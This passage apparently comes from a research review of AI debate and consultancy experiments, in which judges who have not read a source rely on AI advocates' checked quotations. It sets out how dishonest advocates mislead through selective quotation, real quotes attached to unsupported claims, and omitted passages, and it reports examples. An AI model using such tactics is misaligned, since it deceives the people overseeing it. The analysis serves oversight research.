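The correct statement almost eliminated the effect of the out-of-scope one. The two do not conflict, because California can have one minimum wage in 2015 and another in 2016, so the model only has to pick the statement about the right year. A false statement contradicts the correct one, so the model has to choose between them, and its choice depended heavily on their order. The models chose the planted answer 38% of the time when the false statement came first, but only 4% when the correct one did.

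This gives some reason to think that the passages missing from the story consultancies would have changed many of the wrong verdicts. However, the correct statements in this dataset give the answer outright, whereas the judge would have to infer Pashkov's motive from the passage about his invoice. The result also suggests that quotation checks have a benefit that the comparison of single statements does not capture, because if the judge obtains the decisive passage, no invented passage can contradict it.

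### Real quotations that do not support the claim

Two separate figures matter here: how often a model's quotations exist, and how often they support what it says.

Researchers have been training models to quote their sources for several years. *Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes* (2022), by Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, presented an early system called GopherCite. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested whether newer models could quote medical sources from instructions alone. They used four American guidelines, covering heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. A language model generated 222 questions from these guidelines that nurses and other care staff might ask.

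Fourteen models received the same guideline sections and answered the questions. Each had to write two or three short sentences and attach a short exact quotation to every claim. A program then searched the cited section for each quotation, ignoring differences in formatting and accepting an ellipsis if the words on either side occurred in the right order. Under these rules, "The drug is … recommended during pregnancy" would match "The drug is not recommended during pregnancy." Finally, a language model read each claim with its quotations and decided whether they supported every point in it.

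The two figures can be far apart, as the results for six of the models show. The last column also counts claims whose missing support was in the guideline sections, although the model had not quoted it.

| Model | Claims with a real quotation | Claims fully supported by real quotations | Claims supported after adding missing passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
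| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Apart from Claude Haiku 4.5, these models attached real quotations to nearly all their claims, but the share of claims with full support ranged from 33% to 78%. The quotation check is therefore almost no help in identifying which of these five models supports its claims well.

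Zhang and colleagues divide the shortfalls into four kinds. Across all 14 models, their counts add up to 3,145:

| Shortfall | What goes wrong | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | The claim includes a point that the quotation does not mention | 2,725 |
| Strength inflation | A treatment that doctors "may consider" becomes one they "should" use | 293 |
| Scope inflation | A recommendation for people with diabetes becomes one for everyone | 115 |
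| Causal upgrade | An association becomes a cause | 12 |

In one unsupported addition, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation beside this sentence covers low-dose aspirin and its purpose, but not the 12 weeks. A clinician who sees that the quotation is real might assume that it covers the timing too.

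Most of these additions had some basis. When another model searched the guideline sections for the missing support, it found a suitable passage for 92% of Claude Opus 5's additions. A program confirmed that these passages were real, but nobody independently checked whether they were enough to support the additions, so the last column of the table may be somewhat too high.

Part of the problem was the request for a "short" quotation. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked for a quotation that supported every point in the claim, the share of quoted claims with full support rose by an average of 11 percentage points. For Claude Opus 5, the share of all claims with full support rose from 37% to 54%. Its sentences were also long, so each quotation had more to support, but it did worse than GPT-5.4 even among claims of similar length.

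The exact figures depend on the judge and the run, but these differences don't close the gap between having a quotation and having support. Claude Opus 5 reached 43% in two repetitions with the original instructions. Two of the paper's authors labelled 70 claims by hand. They agreed with all 30 of the model judge's verdicts of full support and found full support in a few cases where the judge had not, so the judge may have been slightly too strict. A different model judge, Grok 4.3, was stricter still.

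### Why this is not yet selective quotation

Nobody assigned these models a wrong answer to defend, so the shortfalls look more like careless citation than deception. A dishonest advocate could exploit the same gap by attaching a real quotation to the harmless half of a sentence whose other half is misleading. An attentive judge could notice this, as with other exaggerated claims.

The study could not have detected many subtler forms of selective quotation, because the model that assessed support was given the question, the claim and the quotations, but not the guideline. If a quotation stopped just before an exception, the model could still have rated the claim fully supported. The fragment "Mara trusted the captain" would likewise pass as support for a claim that she trusted him. The support rates therefore measure whether a claim goes beyond its quotation, not whether the quotation fairly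 represents its source.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that a fully supported claim may be medically wrong, for example because the guideline is out of date. A claim can therefore be false even when the quotation beside it is real and supports it.

The better models seldom failed the quotation check, and nearly all of Claude Opus 5's quotations matched the guidelines. That is encouraging for ordinary use, but it does not show how often the model would invent quotations if it had to defend an answer that the source contradicts.

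### An advocate with web sources

Among the newer studies, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* comes closest to consultancy on real documents. In it, GPT-4o argued that a claim about COVID-19 was true or false and cited web pages as evidence. The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific articles. Of the 68 human judges, all living in the United States, half held mainstream views about the pandemic and half believed that the virus was man-made and that masks and vaccines do not work.

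The small overall fall in judges' accuracy during consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%, hides large effects in both directions:

| Judge's initial answer | Advocate | Sessions | Judges right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Honest | 135 | 89.6% |
| Wrong | Honest | 83 | 74.7% |
| Right | Dishonest | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Dishonest | 90 | 18.9% |

Overall, judges were right in about 84% of sessions with an honest advocate and 37% of those with a dishonest one. Dishonest advocates won 63% of their sessions, compared with 40% in Michael and colleagues' story consultancies between people. Some of the wins in the 63% required little persuasion because the judge had already chosen the wrong answer. But dishonest advocates also persuaded about half of the judges who started with the right answer to abandon it.

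Judges' prior beliefs made a difference, though not in the direction one might expect. Judges with mainstream views became less accurate, falling from 63.4% to 56.0%, while sceptical judges improved from 59.3% to 64.3%. The session counts show that most of the difference came from dishonest advocates:

| Judges' views | Honest advocates won | Dishonest advocates won |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 86% | 71% |
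| Sceptical | 82% | 53% |

Sceptical judges may have been more suspicious of an AI system that cited official-looking sources, but the study did not test this explanation. The difference in final accuracy between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.11) after the researchers accounted for repeated judgements by the same people and for some of the judges' characteristics.

General beliefs may not have helped much because many of the claims were specific. For example, someone who believes that masks work could still misjudge the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacterial and viral aerosols than surgical masks.

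Judges' confidence also became less reliable. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. Consultancy raised the average score from 0.266 to 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 a judge would score by always saying 50%.

Debate led to higher accuracy, at 70.1%, but part of the advantage may come from how the judges were chosen. The researchers selected 51 of the consultancy participants to judge the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges had already practised the task.

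### Evidence marks without a check

The researchers adapted their instructions from earlier consultancy experiments, but the evidence marks have a different meaning in this study. The advocate had to put key evidence in v_evidence tags and add the address of the web page. Judges saw the tagged words in green, the colour Khan and colleagues had used for verified quotations. One judge complimented the advocate on how well it had worked the "green highlighted phrases" into its sentences.

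The researchers mention no program that compares the tagged words with the web page, and the advocate apparently decided for itself what to tag. In one version of the instructions, the advocate had to write its points in its own words and tag five to ten of them, so the tagged text did not have to be a quotation. Under the matching instructions for a model judge, evidence counted as "verified" if it came with both tags and a web address, so a sentence the advocate had made up could qualify.

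A program to check the wording would not have solved the problem by itself. The researchers collected search results for each claim and had GPT-4o expand the short extracts so that the advocate had enough material to cite. The tagged words could match this expanded text exactly without appearing on the web page.

The researchers also added misinformation to the sources to imitate what people find online. In the story experiments, the story's text determines what is true, so a judge only has to watch for what the advocate omits or misdescribes. On the open web, a page can be wrong even when the advocate quotes it accurately and in full.

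The study therefore does not measure how well verified quotation works on real sources, and it does not show that the judges did poorly because the check was missing. The subject, the sources and the judges' prior opinions also differed from those in the story experiments.

Its transcripts do show that evidence can mislead without invented figures. One false claim is that an early Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine, BNT162b1, produced little increase in the antibodies that neutralise the virus. To defend this claim, the advocate reported that antibody levels after vaccination were 1.9 to 4.6 times those of people who had recovered from COVID-19, and called this modest. The judge, a language model playing a person with sceptical views, asked why such an increase should count as small, then asked for a comparison with other vaccines.

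The advocate replied that a second Pfizer vaccine had produced a "stronger response", 3.8 times the level in recovered patients, although 3.8 lies within the range for the first vaccine. It added that Moderna's vaccine was more than 94% effective, but that figure measures protection against disease, not antibody levels. The judge decided the claim was true. A program that checked each number against its source would not have caught either mistake.

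## Why a judge cannot read concealment from silence

A judge could respond to selective quotation by treating anything the advocate fails to show as evidence against the advocate's case. Economists have studied this response since around 1980, usually in models where a seller takes the place of the advocate and a buyer takes the place of the judge. The seller can withhold evidence but cannot forge it, like an advocate whose quotations are checked. If the buyer knows enough about what the seller could have shown, this response leads the seller to reveal everything. A judge who has not read the source knows much less, so the advocate can still hide things.

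### How silence gives a seller away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether the law needs to make sellers disclose what they know, or whether a ban on lying is enough. In his example, a seller offers a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. The seller can give a number, give a minimum or say nothing, but any statement must be true, because buyers can count the apples later. The buyers reason like this:

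1. If the seller promises "at least six" apples, there must be exactly six. With seven, the seller would have promised at least seven and charged more.
2. The same holds for every other number, so a minimum is as informative as an exact count.
3. If the seller says nothing, the box must be empty, because a seller with even one apple would have gained by mentioning it.

A seller who expects buyers to think this way may as well give the true number. Economists call this process *unravelling*. Grossman shows that it works even against a monopolist who will never deal with the same buyers again. Buyers can reason this way without any experience of the seller, as long as they understand what the seller wants.

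Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data, who can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. Let x be the data, r(x) the salesman's report, and E[quality | …] the quality that the buyer expects on the basis of one or the other. The salesman can always report everything, so he conceals data only if the buyer's estimate does not suffer:

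E[quality | x] ≤ E[quality | r(x)] for every x

Averaged over all possible data, both sides equal the average quality of all products, so the left side can't be smaller than the right except in cases with zero probability. The salesman therefore gains nothing by concealing data, and anything he does hide doesn't matter to the buyer.

The same argument applies to an advocate. Suppose the judge knows that the advocate has exactly one relevant passage. After reading it, the judge would put the chance that the advocate's answer is right at 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% or 10%, and these five cases are equally likely. If every advocate stayed silent, the judge would estimate the average, 50%. An advocate with a 90% or 70% passage would do better to quote it. The judge's estimate after silence would then be 30%, the average of the other three cases, so an advocate with a 50% passage would quote it too. That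 lowers the estimate to 20%, so an advocate with a 30% passage would also quote it. Only the 10% passage is left, and the judge can infer it from silence.

Both proofs depend on what the buyer knows. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom points out that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and so can detect concealment.

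### When the advocate may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers are reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts, even when releasing it would not harm future earnings. In his model, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises it, a manager may have no evidence, and one who has some can pretend to have none.

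This changes the example with the five passages. Suppose now that half of all advocates have no relevant passage, and that their answers are right 50% of the time. The other half are spread evenly over the five cases. Advocates with a 90%, 70% or 50% passage still quote it. Silence is then worth

(0.5 × 50% + 0.1 × 30% + 0.1 × 10%) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 41%

Advocates whose passages would leave the judge's confidence at 10% or 30% now do better to stay silent. The judge can work out that two in seven silent advocates are hiding a passage, but not which ones. If nine in ten advocates had no relevant passage, silence would leave the judge's confidence at 49%, barely below where it started.

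*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* finds that in several earlier models, unravelling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and its holder cannot prove that there is no more. In the paper's own model, an investor does not know how long a fund traded privately before it opened to the public, so the manager can drop early months with poor returns and present the rest as the whole trading record. Similarly, an advocate can start a quotation just after the inconvenient sentence, and the judge will not know that there was an earlier part.

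*Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) lists other reasons why unravelling can fail. Disclosure may use up a limited resource, such as an advocate's allowance of characters. The evidence may also be only partly verifiable, so that some holders of good evidence cannot distinguish themselves from holders of worse evidence. For example, the fragment "Mara trusted the captain" matches both a story in which she trusts him without reservation and one in which she trusts him only when he is sober. An honest advocate can include the full stop after "captain", but the program strips punctuation before it searches, so the verification mark beside the quotation does not confirm that the sentence ends there.

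*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) builds on earlier findings that unravelling can also stop short when the judge's choices are discrete, such as accepting or rejecting an answer. Suppose that a judge accepts any answer with more than a 50% chance of being right, and that advocates whose passages make their answers 90%, 70% or 30% likely to be right all give the same vague but true description of what they have. If the three cases are equally common, the average is 63%, so the judge accepts every answer. The advocate with the strongest passage gains nothing by revealing more, and while it stays vague, the judge accepts the weakest answer too. Michael and colleagues' leaderboard did give advocates a reason to reveal more, because it rewarded them according to the judge's confidence in their answers.

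### A story with 40 passages

Concealment is also possible when the judge knows how much evidence exists but can see only a little of it. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, describe an election with ten voters. A speaker knows how all ten will vote and names three who support candidate A. In a friendly conversation, this suggests that A will win, because the speaker has presumably picked typical voters. The same three names are weak evidence if the speaker wants the listener to believe that A will win, whether or not it is true.

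A simple model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a story has 40 passages relevant to the question. Each independently favours the right answer with probability 0.6 and the wrong answer with probability 0.4. The judge knows these figures and initially considers both answers equally likely.

Suppose first that the judge sees five passages drawn at random, and all five favour the same answer. This has probability 0.6⁵ if that answer is right and 0.4⁵ if it is wrong, so the odds are

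(0.6 ÷ 0.4)⁵ ≈ 7.6 to 1

When five random passages all agree, the judge should be about 88% confident in the answer they support. But they all agree only 9% of the time, and a judge who always followed the majority would be right in 68% of cases.

If the advocate chooses the five passages, the judge will see five favourable ones in practically every session, whether the advocate is honest or dishonest, and so should remain at 50%. A story contains on average 16 passages that favour the wrong answer, and a dishonest advocate needs only five. It will fail to find five in about three stories out of 100,000, and an honest advocate will fail even less often.

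The judge can ask for more. This table assumes that advocates always meet the demand if they can, and that the judge believes only those who do:

| Favourable passages demanded | Honest advocate succeeds | Dishonest advocate succeeds | Chance that a successful advocate is honest | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 98.4% | 50% | 51% |
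| 15 | 99.9% | 68.3% | 59% | 66% |
| 20 | 92.6% | 13.0% | 88% | 90% |
| 25 | 44.0% | 0.3% | 99% | 72% |

Twenty passages chosen by the advocate justify about as much confidence as five random ones that agree. Twenty is also the best number to demand. A judge who read all 40 passages and followed the majority would be no more accurate, because an advocate who can produce 20 has shown that at least half of the passages support its side. A judge who demands 25 turns away more than half of the honest advocates.

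A judge who has to see half of the relevant passages loses most of the benefit of not reading the source. Michael and colleagues' human advocates revealed 5.8% of the story on average, which would be just over two passages if the story were divided into 40 of equal length.

### How fragile the model is

The calculation for 20 passages depends on the judge knowing that the story has 40 relevant passages. If it had 80, a dishonest advocate could find 20 in more than 99% of cases. The judge would have to demand 40 to get a useful answer, but a judge who has not read the story has no good way to count its relevant passages.

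The share of favourable passages matters too. If it is 0.55 instead of 0.6, honest advocates can produce 20 passages 79% of the time and dishonest ones 32% of the time. The story experiments probably tend towards such close cases, because the experimenters chose wrong answers that had tempted readers.

The least realistic assumption is that the passages are independent. Passages from the same scene usually favour the same answer, and a character who lies in one line may repeat the lie in the next. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 40 passages form eight scenes of five, and that the passages in each scene all agree. Five passages from one scene then give odds of only 1.5 to 1, because they count as one piece of evidence. A demand for 20 passages becomes a demand for four scenes, which honest advocates meet 83% of the time and dishonest ones 41%, compared with 93% and 13% if the passages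 were independent.

The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that all favourable passages are equally strong, whereas in a real story one passage may settle the question. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data. The salesman reports the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one reported. A judge could learn from an advocate's selection in the same way, since the best five passages for a wrong answer will usually be weaker than the best five for a right one, but only if the judge can assess their strength from short extracts. The judge also cannot assume that the advocate always leads with its strongest evidence. In the *Selected Facts* model, a sender who chooses which fact to reveal sometimes holds back the strongest, so the receiver has to allow for an understated case.

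### Rules about which evidence counts

A judge who can see only a few passages can still set conditions they must meet. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study a listener who can check only one of two facts. In one example, a job applicant describes two previous jobs to an employer who has time to question only one of the former employers.

Suppose the applicant's performance in each of two jobs has a score between 0 and 1, with all combinations equally likely. The employer wants to hire only applicants whose scores add up to at least 1. If the employer always checks the first job and hires anyone with at least 1/2, a quarter of the decisions are wrong. If the applicant chooses which job to present and the pass mark stays the same, the error rate is still a quarter. Every deserving applicant can now pass, but so can people with one good score and one very poor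 one. Raising the pass mark to 2/3 reduces the errors to one in six, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better. The employer then rejects some deserving applicants, such as one with 0.6 in both jobs, but hires fewer undeserving ones.

They also explain why errors remain under any rule. Suppose one applicant did well in both jobs, another only in the first, and a third only in the second. The employer wants only the applicant who did well in both. Whichever job the employer checks, one of the weaker applicants would look just as good, so the probabilities of a wrong decision across the three add up to at least one. A judge who can see only one quotation has the same difficulty, because an advocate with two good passages looks like an advocate with one.

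Checking at random can help if the speaker first has to commit to a full account. In another example, a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to question only one of them. Each witness could give any of ten versions of events, and all combinations are equally likely. The lawyer must first state which version each witness gives, and the judge then tosses a coin to decide whom to question. If the witnesses in fact agree, the lawyer has misdescribed at least one of them and risks exposure half the time. The judge is wrong in 5% of cases. Without the coin toss, the best rule is wrong in 9%, because the lawyer knows in advance which statement the judge will check.

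Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) consider a speaker who chooses which evidence to show. There are five facts, and each is equally likely to support the speaker or not. The listener wants to agree if at least three do, but the speaker can show only two. If the listener accepts any two supporting facts, the listener is wrong in 10 of the 32 possible cases, those in which exactly two facts support the speaker. The listener can do better by dividing the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and requiring both facts shown to come from the same group. A speaker with at least three supporting facts can always comply, because two of them will be in the same group, but a speaker with only two usually can't. This reduces the errors from 10 cases to 4, although the listener still sees just two facts.

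The same idea makes five quotations more useful in the 40-passage model. Suppose the judge names ten passages in advance, such as every fourth one, and demands five favourable passages from those ten. Honest advocates succeed 83% of the time and dishonest ones 37%, so a judge who believes only successful advocates is right in 73% of cases, compared with 50% when the five passages could come from anywhere in the story. To enforce such a rule, the judge would need to know where each quotation comes from. The transcripts that Michael and colleagues printed give positions, but the verification marks do not.

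### What a missing passage shows

The judge can also draw conclusions when an advocate fails to produce good evidence. Suppose that honest advocates can show a decisive passage in 60% of cases and dishonest ones never can. An advocate who shows one must be honest. If the advocate doesn't, the chance that it is honest falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 29%

Silence here is moderately bad news, but two in seven of the silent advocates are still honest. How bad the news is depends on the 60%:

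| Honest advocates who can show a decisive passage | Chance that a silent advocate is honest |
|---|---|
| 95% | 5% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 20% | 44% |

For Grossman's buyers, the chance that a true claim can be proved is nearly 100%, since every seller who has apples can show them. A judge who hasn't read the story must guess that chance for each question, because some right answers rest on one clear sentence, while others rest on the tone of a whole scene, which no short extract can convey.

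An honest advocate may also fail to quote a decisive passage. When GPT-4 defended the right answer in the consultancy about Pashkov, it never mentioned the invoice in the stolen car. A judge who treated this silence as an admission would have reached the wrong verdict.

The calculation is about evidence *for* the advocate's answer. Selective quotation usually hides evidence *against* it, and the judge can infer much less from silence about that evidence. Suppose the judge asks for any passage that rules out the advocate's answer. An honest advocate truthfully replies that there is none. A dishonest advocate who knows of one can give the same reply. If every dishonest advocate does so, honest and dishonest advocates give that reply equally often, and the judge's estimate stays at 50%.

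If some dishonest advocates give way when asked, a judge who keeps asking and finds nothing should trust the advocate slightly more. Suppose that half of advocates are honest, and that a dishonest one produces the damaging passage in 20% of cases. The judge catches those who produce it, and the chance that any other advocate is honest rises from 50% to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.8), or about 56%. The exception is a judge who has a separate reason to think that the passage exists, such as a stolen invoice that must have ended up somewhere. That judge can ask for the passage specifically and treat a refusal as evidence of concealment.

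### When someone wants the truth known

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a decision-maker may not need competition between parties to get all the relevant information. A decision-maker who understands the parties' strategies, is well informed about the relevant facts and knows what the parties want can get everything from a single interested party, as Grossman's buyers do. For a less sophisticated or less informed decision-maker, competition is not generally enough, though sufficiently opposed interests help.

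Gentzkow and Kamenica describe the condition that Milgrom and Roberts identified for full disclosure, which is that at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is. Consultancy doesn't meet this condition in half of its sessions, because when the advocate has to defend the wrong answer, nobody in the conversation wants the judge to learn the right one. Adding a second advocate for the other answer would meet the condition in principle, since one of the two would always want the judge to believe the right answer. The second advocate would still have to find the decisive passage and have room to quote it. The next section covers experiments with second advocates and other forms of questioning.

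### Which assumptions the story experiments meet

The unravelling argument has several requirements, and the experiments with hidden stories meet some of them:

| Requirement | In the story experiments |
|---|---|
| The advocate cannot forge evidence | Met for tagged quotations, but not for the claims around them |
| The judge knows which verdict the advocate wants | Met |
| The judge knows that the advocate has access to all the evidence | Met |
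| The judge knows what evidence could exist | Not met |
| The judge can tell whether the advocate has shown everything | Not met |
| The advocate can show as much as it likes at no cost | Not met, because of limits on length and, for Michael and colleagues, a penalty for each extra round |
| The judge assumes the worst about anything missing | Met by some judges |

The quotation check provides only the first of these requirements. The next two come from the design of consultancy. Software could in principle relax the limits on length, but the judge would then see more of the source. The two requirements about what exists and whether the advocate has shown all of it are harder to meet, because someone would have to read the story for the judge.

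Assuming the worst is also unwise when the other requirements fail. In the example with a 60% chance of a decisive passage, a judge who rejected every advocate without one would be right 80% of the time but would turn away 40% of the honest advocates. If only 20% of honest advocates had such a passage, the judge would be right 60% of the time and would turn away 80% of them.

The experiments could supply some of the missing numbers, because researchers know which advocates were honest. They could count how often honest and dishonest advocates each produced a passage that seemed decisive, and tell future judges. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Michael and colleagues report such a count. The rates would probably change once judges began to insist on a decisive passage, because dishonest advocates would have more reason to look for real passages that merely seem decisive. The more often they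 found one, the less reason a judge would have to trust an advocate who showed such a passage.

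## What can be added to verification

To counter selective quotation, a judge has to get the passages the advocate leaves out, or at least notice that something is missing. The judge can ask more questions, software can show more of the source, or a second advocate can quote what the first one omits. Under a more recent proposal, a claim is accepted only after it has passed enough checks that a false claim would probably fail.

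### More questions

When Khan and colleagues ran longer consultancies with model judges, the extra rounds raised accuracy but also made honest advocates less persuasive. If honest advocates went from winning 80% of their sessions to 75%, and dishonest ones from 72% to 55%, accuracy would rise from 54% to 60%, but the judge would reject five more honest advocates in every hundred.

Asking more questions may have made the judges less trusting, but the extra rounds also left room for more quotations. If each argument could still have 300 words, a judge who read six arguments may have seen twice as much evidence as one who read three. Varying the number of rounds while keeping the total number of words fixed would separate these explanations.

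Human judges did not do significantly better when they asked the questions themselves (interactive consultancy) than when they read a transcript in which GPT-4-Turbo had asked them (static consultancy). With about 240 verdicts for each version, chance alone could produce a seven-point gap, so Khan and colleagues could have missed a modest benefit. The comparison also doesn't show how much questions help, because both versions included them.

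In consultancy, judges rarely went wrong by stopping too soon. Of the roughly 25 wrong verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, about two came after a single round and about one came immediately after the judge switched answers. In debate, stopping at these two points contributed to a third of the wrong verdicts. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both situations. This would take little effort, but it would probably help more in debate.

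### An interrogation that succeeded

Michael and colleagues print one consultancy in which persistent questions exposed an omission. The story is about a convict, Asa Graybar, who lets doctors alter his body so that he can work on another planet. People with such bodies are called changelings, and the question is about the main benefit of becoming one. The advocate defended the wrong answer, that changelings gain superhuman powers.

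The judge kept asking for the text around a sentence on the advantages of changeling bodies. The advocate first described the passage instead of quoting it, and later quoted a different part. The transcript gives the position of each quotation in the story, so the judge could ask for the words between positions 844 and 866. At this point the judge gave the advocate's answer a 65% probability.

The advocate quoted "Unfortunately for planetary development companies" and then "High pay lured few", but the position numbers showed a gap between them. The judge's confidence fell to 40%, and the judge demanded the complete passage. The missing words were "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". After reading them, the judge gave the advocate's answer a 10% probability and chose the correct answer. The judge remarked that the "dodginess around the quotes" had not helped the advocate.

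This worked because the judge could see where the gap was. In the consultancy about Pashkov, the decisive scene was far from most of the quotations, and nothing in the transcript gave the judge a reason to ask about a stolen car. The method also takes time, since the advocate in the successful interrogation wrote at least nine replies, while human consultancies averaged four rounds. Printing the position of every quotation is easy, though, and would let judges in other experiments notice such gaps.

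### Showing more of the source

A larger quotation allowance mainly helps advocates who want to show more of the story. A dishonest advocate can fill it with more passages that favour the wrong answer. There seems to be plenty of room for a larger allowance, since human advocates revealed only 5.8% of the story on average. But at 500 characters per turn, an advocate would need 28 turns to reveal half of an average story, and by then the judge would be close to simply reading it.

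Software could instead show the text around each quotation automatically. Extending every quotation to the end of its sentence would add few words and prevent fragments such as "Mara trusted the captain". Showing more would catch some longer omissions. In the consultancy about Pashkov, the advocate cut off the report of the Cubans' arrest, and the invoice appeared within the next 76 words and punctuation marks. A program that always showed the next 80 would have revealed the invoice.

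Showing 80 words of context on each side of ten quotations would add 1,600 words, or about a third of an average story. An advocate who knew about the rule could also choose passages whose context wouldn't weaken its case. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Michael and colleagues tested automatic context, so its effect on verdicts in these experiments is unknown.

Another untested option is to let the judge search the source without going through the advocate. The judge in the Pashkov consultancy knew that Pashkov had pocketed an invoice, and a search for "invoice" would probably have led to the stolen car. Search would help judges who already have a clue, but it would help less when the decisive passage uses unexpected words or the judge does not suspect anything.

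Software can show random extracts without any clue about where to look, but they are likely to miss a single decisive passage. A random 5.8% of the story has about a 6% chance of including a particular short passage. If any one of three separate passages would settle the question, the chance of including at least one is about 16%. Random extracts are more useful when the evidence is spread across the story, as in the 40-passage model.

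A program could also look for evidence against the advocate's answer. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to search medical guidelines for missing support, and a similar search could look for contradictions. The judge would still have to trust the searching model not to miss or hide anything. In the story experiments, a model that could find such evidence reliably could probably answer the question itself. The search would be more useful where finding relevant passages is much easier than interpreting them. This is only a proposal, and its value would depend on how often the model finds passages that the advocate left out.

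Giving judges some access to the source may also change how they use the arguments. Michael and colleagues describe two experiments from 2022 in which Parrish and colleagues let judges read the whole passage for 90 seconds. Debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues suspect that the debaters added little to what judges could learn by skimming, so judges may have paid little attention to them. But these debates were also shorter than those Michael and colleagues ran, and judges could not ask questions, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of access. They also didn't test whether a judge could use a few minutes with the source to check a lone advocate's quotations.

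### A second advocate

In debate, the judge doesn't have to guess what the advocate left out, because an opponent who has read the source can quote it. Debate produced higher accuracy than consultancy in most of the main experiments:

| Debaters | Judges | Accuracy in debate | Difference from consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 76% | +22 points |
| GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | +10 points |
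| People | People | 84% | +10 points |
| GPT-4 | People | 78% | −2 points |

Khan and colleagues ran the experiments with GPT-4-Turbo, and Michael and colleagues ran the other two. The three gains were statistically significant, but the small difference for GPT-4 was not.

Debate helped judges more than a lone advocate did, without giving them more to read. Khan and colleagues allowed each debater 150 words per argument, half as many as a lone advocate, so the total was the same. Michael and colleagues' human debates were about a third shorter than their consultancies and revealed only 3.5% of the story. Michael and colleagues suggest that an opponent makes unsupported claims more informative. If the opponent cannot refute a claim, the judge has some reason to believe it without seeing a quotation. Similarly, if neither debater can find a passage against an answer, that is better evidence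 for the answer than a lone advocate's failure to find one, provided that the opponent has searched properly.

Of the 16 human judges who answered Khan and colleagues' questionnaire, 75% said that debates were easier to judge than consultancies, and 19% saw no difference.

Extra rounds did not affect debate the way they affected consultancy. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, debate accuracy did not improve with more rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after the second round. Letting the judge intervene did not change human judges' accuracy in debate and made model judges less accurate. If an opponent is already asking for the missing evidence, a judge who hasn't read the source may have little to add.

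### When the opponent misses the passage

An opponent helps only if it finds the right quotation. Judges in Khan and colleagues' trials were wrong in 12% of debates, and in 67% of those cases the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. Often the story contained a passage that clearly supported the right answer or disproved the opponent's claim, but the debater did not use it. Debaters also repeated earlier quotations instead of finding new ones. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, the honest side's weak use of evidence contributed to 46% of the errors.

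Poor quotations by the honest debater contributed to 67% of wrong verdicts in debate, and the judge's failure to extract key evidence from a dishonest advocate contributed to 74% of those in consultancy. Because debate had far fewer errors, these shares amount to about 8% of all debates and about 16% of all consultancies. The two categories don't cover exactly the same mistakes, but the comparison suggests that an opponent prevented many omissions from deciding the outcome.

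In GPT-4's debates, both sides were weak. More than a third of the material it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. Judges rated how well the GPT-4 debaters answered each other at 1.6 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.5 for people. A second advocate adds little if it repeats itself and ignores its opponent. Current models would probably argue and search better than this early one, but the dishonest side would improve too.

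A true quotation can even lead a judge to the wrong answer if the honest debater is careless. In one debate from Michael and colleagues, the question was about the title of a story called "Jupiter's Joke". The honest debater wrote that some stolen emeralds were already on Jupiter. The opponent replied with a real quotation placing them on Mars, and the honest debater admitted misreading the story. The emeralds' location had little to do with the question, but the judge treated the mistake as a lie and chose the wrong answer with 90% confidence.

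In another 26% of the debate errors in Khan and colleagues' trials, the answer was difficult to show with quotations, and in 14% it required large inferences from the text. A better opponent might help in these cases, but no short extract could settle them.

### Two separate cases

Double consultancy, the strongest alternative to debate in the experiments by Arnesen and colleagues, is a simpler way to show both sides. Like a short debate, it requires two arguments, but the advocates don't respond to each other, so software can generate both arguments at the same time.

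The main benefit of double consultancy is that the judge sees a decisive passage more often. In the earlier example, honest advocates can show one in 60% of cases and dishonest advocates never can. Only half of the advocates in ordinary consultancy are honest, so the judge sees a decisive passage in 30% of sessions. Double consultancy always includes an honest advocate, which raises the share to 60%.

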